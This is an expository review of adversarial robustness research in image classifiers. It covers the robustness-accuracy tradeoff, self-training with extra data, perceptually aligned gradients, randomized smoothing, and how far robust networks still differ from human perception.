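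Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the tradeoff to the usual definition of robust error. That definition penalises a model whenever its output changes within the perturbation budget, even where the true label probabilities also change. They propose comparing the model's output at each perturbed point with the true probabilities at that point. Under this definition, a model that matches the true probabilities everywhere is optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

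The new definition removes the conflict partly by changing what counts as a failure. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, an attacked input has the weak features of the wrong class, so the true probabilities at that point usually favour the wrong label. The Bayes-optimal model would score perfectly under the new definition, even though the attack still causes it to misclassify inputs.

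### How far the robust boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) proves a limit on how much robustness can change a two-class classifier, with no restriction on the classifier's complexity. Within any bounded region, the decision boundary with the lowest robust error lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes-optimal boundary. If the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, the limit tightens to a constant times ε.

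Their introduction says the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, however flexible. The two results are compatible for three reasons.

- The new theorem bounds a distance, not an error rate. In the worked example, a typical input is only about 0.03 from the Bayes-optimal boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, because moving every weak feature by that much reverses their average. With ε = 0.06, a boundary could move by just ε and pass nearly all the data.
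- The theorem assumes that each class has a continuous probability density. The strong feature in the artificial problem takes only the values +1 and −1, so it has no density.
- The constants depend on the distribution and usually grow with the number of dimensions. In the smooth case, the constant is proportional to d if the other properties of the distribution stay fixed.

The finite-data version requires on the order of (1/ε)^k examples, where k is at least 3d/2. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 examples, ignoring constants. The result is a reason to expect small changes at small budgets in low-dimensional problems, but it gives no usable guarantee for photographs.

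### How far the gap has closed

If a shortage of data causes part of the loss in accuracy, extra images, even unlabelled ones, should reduce it. Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues and two other groups introduced in 2019, uses such images in two steps. First, an ordinary model trains on the labelled images and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. A second model then trains on both sets, with an objective that rewards accuracy on clean images and robustness to perturbed ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never raises standard error above the ordinary model's.

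They also compared methods on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times the size of the labelled training set. The table gives accuracies in percent at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD. The result for TRADES with extra images comes from Carmon and colleagues.

| Training method | Standard, no extra images | Robust, no extra images | Standard, extra images | Robust, extra images |
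|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images improved both the standard and the robust accuracy of adversarial training and TRADES. They also improved the ordinary model, so the fair comparison is between models trained on the same data. In that comparison, the loss of standard accuracy shrank by about two fifths for both methods, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES.

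The tradeoff also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, standard accuracy rose slightly even without extra images, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

Artificial images can replace collected ones. Pang and colleagues trained on one million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reached the top ranks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models.

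Better training methods without extra data have brought smaller gains. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use weaker perturbations for training images close to the decision boundary. They found that this hardly affects robustness and can improve accuracy on clean images. They also train the network to respond consistently to blends of two perturbed versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 51.76% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, compared with 50.96% for plain adversarial training of the same network. Standard accuracy was almost unchanged, at 87.54% compared with 87.49%.

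## Perceptually aligned gradients: causes, tests and uses

Tsipras and colleagues also reported that adversarial training makes a network's gradients easier for people to interpret. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of a test image and displayed the result as a picture. For standard models, the picture looked like noise. For adversarially trained models, it showed edges and other features that a person would use to recognise the object. They only clipped and rescaled the values for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate processing to get anything readable from a standard network's gradients.

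"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also used PGD with much larger budgets than in training, raising the ℓ2 budget from 1 to 40 on Restricted ImageNet. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, a budget of 40 allows a typical change of about 26 levels out of 255 in every pixel value, compared with less than one level in training. With robust models, the perturbed images often looked like a different class, while with standard models they looked like the original with noise added. Blending the original image with the perturbed one gave a smooth, plausible transition between the two classes. Until then, such transitions had mostly come from generative models, which are built to create images.

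The large perturbations also helped to rule out false robustness, in which a model resists PGD only because its gradients are no use to the attacker. Following these models' gradients produced recognisable images of other classes, so the gradients were clearly informative.

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training brings a model closer to human vision by teaching it to ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore. Their evidence was a set of example images. They did not measure alignment numerically or test it with human viewers, and they called the experiments "only exploratory".

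### Two meanings of the term

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers use "perceptually aligned gradients" for two different observations. One is that a single gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, and the other is that many successive gradient steps can generate an image of a chosen class.

A gradient can trace the outline of a dog without showing how to turn the dog into a cat. Generating the cat is harder because the gradient must also stay meaningful at every intermediate image, and these images may look unlike anything in the training set.

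### Smoothed networks

The effect could have been a peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, who coined the term, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + u) ], where u is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

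The program classifies an image by adding random noise to many copies of it, running each copy through a base network f and averaging the class probabilities. A small change to the image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so the average cannot change abruptly. One can use the averaged probabilities to calculate an ℓ2 distance within which no perturbation changes the prediction. PGD tests cannot give such a guarantee. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the program estimates the average from a limited number of copies.

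Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with random noise added but no adversarial perturbations. They smoothed it with σ = 0.5 and repeated the attack with an ℓ2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class, so perceptually aligned gradients do not require adversarial training.

With more noise (σ = 1), the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while with less (σ = 0.25) it scattered fragments of the object across the image. More noise also makes a smoothed network more robust and less accurate. Images that Kaur and colleagues generated from a blurry random start often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

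They did not determine the cause. The averaging itself may be part of it, since SmoothGrad, an older visualisation method, also uses averaging to make the gradients of standard networks clearer.

### Training gradients to be aligned

If robustness produces aligned gradients, training a network to have aligned gradients might also make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by minimising

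L(f(x), y) + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f(x)ₜ , g(x, t) ) ]

Here f(x)ₜ is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is a target direction in which image x should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the target direction, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The cosine depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size, which matters because other researchers had already linked smaller gradients to robustness. Training uses no perturbed images.

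The simplest targets point from x towards a picture of class t: a fixed training image, the average of the class or the most similar training image. Ganz and colleagues also took targets from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and Bayes' rule turns two such estimates into a target:

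∇ₓ log p(t | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | t) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right when it is given the class and the second when it is not. Ganz and colleagues used a medium noise level because the directions are unrelated to the image at high noise and have no visible meaning at low noise.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in percent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

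| Training | Standard | Robust, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one fixed image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: most similar image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

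Every kind of target made the network much more robust, but standard accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points, more than it did with either form of adversarial training. The accuracy loss is therefore not specific to training on perturbed images.

The results were better for a vision transformer, a more flexible architecture. Diffusion targets gave it 85.75% standard accuracy and 61.02% robust accuracy in ℓ2, compared with 72.81% and 42.99% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Its standard accuracy also exceeded the 80.51% from ordinary training. Ganz and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too small for such a flexible network, so the extra constraint helps. The simpler targets gave the transformer only 15.47% robust accuracy in ℓ2 at most.

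Increasing λ improved robustness and, as judged by eye, alignment. Adding the alignment term to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59% and ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%. These experiments show that training for alignment produces robustness, but they do not prove that alignment itself is the cause. Constraining the gradient at every training image may also smooth the network in other ways, and the diffusion model adds information about natural images.

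### Sensitivity to unnatural changes

Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and many researchers picture them as lying on a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all images. A small step along the surface changes one natural image into another, for example by slightly turning a dog's head. A step off the surface adds something natural images don't contain, such as a faint pattern of static.

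Their theorem equates two ratios. Let u be random normal noise with standard deviation σ, and let u_off be the part of it that points off the manifold. As σ approaches zero,

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] → ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The left side divides the model's response to off-manifold noise by its response to all the noise. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If the gradient has length 5, with a component of 4 along the manifold and 3 off it, both ratios are 9/25, or 36%. The proof approximates the change in output from a small step u as ∇f · u. The average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖² for the full noise and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for the off-manifold part, so σ² cancels in the ratio.

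A model that is insensitive to off-manifold changes therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold. The theorem does not show that such gradients look meaningful to people, or that robust training produces them. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training does produce them because it discourages sensitivity in every direction, while a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell natural images of different classes apart. The classifier can lose off-manifold sensitivity without making more errors on the training images, so robust training reduces that sensitivity first.

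They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image, here to 128 numbers, and reconstructs it. This gave them an estimate of the 128 directions along the manifold at each image, out of 3,072 possible directions. They also measured how closely a classifier's gradients resemble those of a diffusion model, using LPIPS, a measure of image similarity that matches human judgements fairly well. As they strengthened the robust training, the models passed through three regimes:

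- **Weak robustness:** The models are accurate, but still too sensitive to off-manifold changes, and their gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below sensitivity along the manifold, which has hardly changed. The models are still accurate, and their gradients most resemble those of the diffusion model.
- **Excessive robustness:** Sensitivity along the manifold falls too. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less like those of the diffusion model.

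The pattern was similar for adversarial training, randomized smoothing and a penalty on large gradients. It suggests that a classifier loses much of its accuracy when it stops responding to differences between natural images. More robust classifiers therefore do not always have better-aligned gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity first. They would have preferred to compare the gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but that classifier is unknown for photographs, so they used the diffusion model instead.

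The explanation also fails in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The strong feature there is always +1 or −1, so the data lie on two flat sheets, along which only the weak features vary. The robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature, so its gradient is perpendicular to the sheets. The link between robustness and low off-manifold sensitivity has therefore been observed in images but does not hold for all data.

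### Generating images and reusing features

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier per dataset to generate images, fill in missing regions, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen low-resolution pictures. Each classifier had been trained only to label images, and for each task they changed the pixels by gradient steps that raised a class score.

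Diffusion models have since become much better image generators, but robust classifiers can help steer them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) used a robust classifier's gradients to push the developing image towards a chosen class, because a standard classifier's gradients can raise the class score through changes that nobody can see. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its guiding classifier with PGD for the same reason.

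A robust model's internal representation (the values in its last layer before the output) also retains more of what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Logan Engstrom and colleagues changed one image until its representation closely matched that of a second image. The result looked like the second image when they used a robust model, but often still looked like the first when they used a standard model.

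These representations are useful for other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), by Hadi Salman and colleagues, compared robust and standard ImageNet models as starting points for 12 other classification tasks and for locating and outlining objects. The robust models consistently did as well or better, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. Standard accuracy on the original task therefore doesn't fully measure what a model has learned.

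Adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered images when the task is to judge similarity. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. They used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people have chosen which of two images looks more like a third. A standard CLIP model with a ConvNeXt-B image encoder matched people's choices in 87.2% of cases, and an adversarially fine-tuned version did so in 92.3%. When an attacker could change each pixel value in the third image by up to 4/255, agreement fell to 0.0% for the standard model and 81.9% for the robust one.

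When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned both models on NIGHTS itself, the robust model lost its advantage on unmodified images, scoring 95.0% to the standard model's 95.4%. The robust models were also less accurate than the standard ones at ordinary classification. Adversarial training seems to favour features that matter for human similarity judgements, but a standard model can learn to use such features if it is trained on examples of those judgements.

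A good measure of similarity also helps to explain a classifier's decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) look for a small, meaningful change to an image that would alter a standard classifier's answer. They measure the size of the change with a robust model's features, because pixel distances would allow changes that fool the classifier without explaining its decision.

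Recognisable features may reduce privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that attackers could generally reconstruct more about the faces in a more robust model's training data.

### Remaining differences from human perception

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used human participants to test how closely networks match human perception. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces almost the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural one. If the network matched human perception, people would recognise both as the same thing. Participants often could not recognise metamers made from a network's later layers. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise but did not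 eliminate the mismatch with human perception.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They sampled this set by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples vary substantially. This number was about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, and about 250 for the most robust networks.

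Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance. Most samples looked like noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples, while one with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

These results seem to conflict with the convincing pictures from earlier studies, which used different starting points. Tsipras and colleagues started from photographs, and Kaur and colleagues from random images that already had the typical colours and layout of the class. Purely random pixels have much less structure for the gradient to build on. The 90% confidence threshold is also high, since robust networks usually assign only 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly. The samples therefore show what these networks classify with unusual confidence,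 not how they respond to typical photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues connect this to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. They regard adversarial examples as a simple, perceptual case of misalignment, and warn that ensuring good behaviour across all possible text and image inputs may be even harder.
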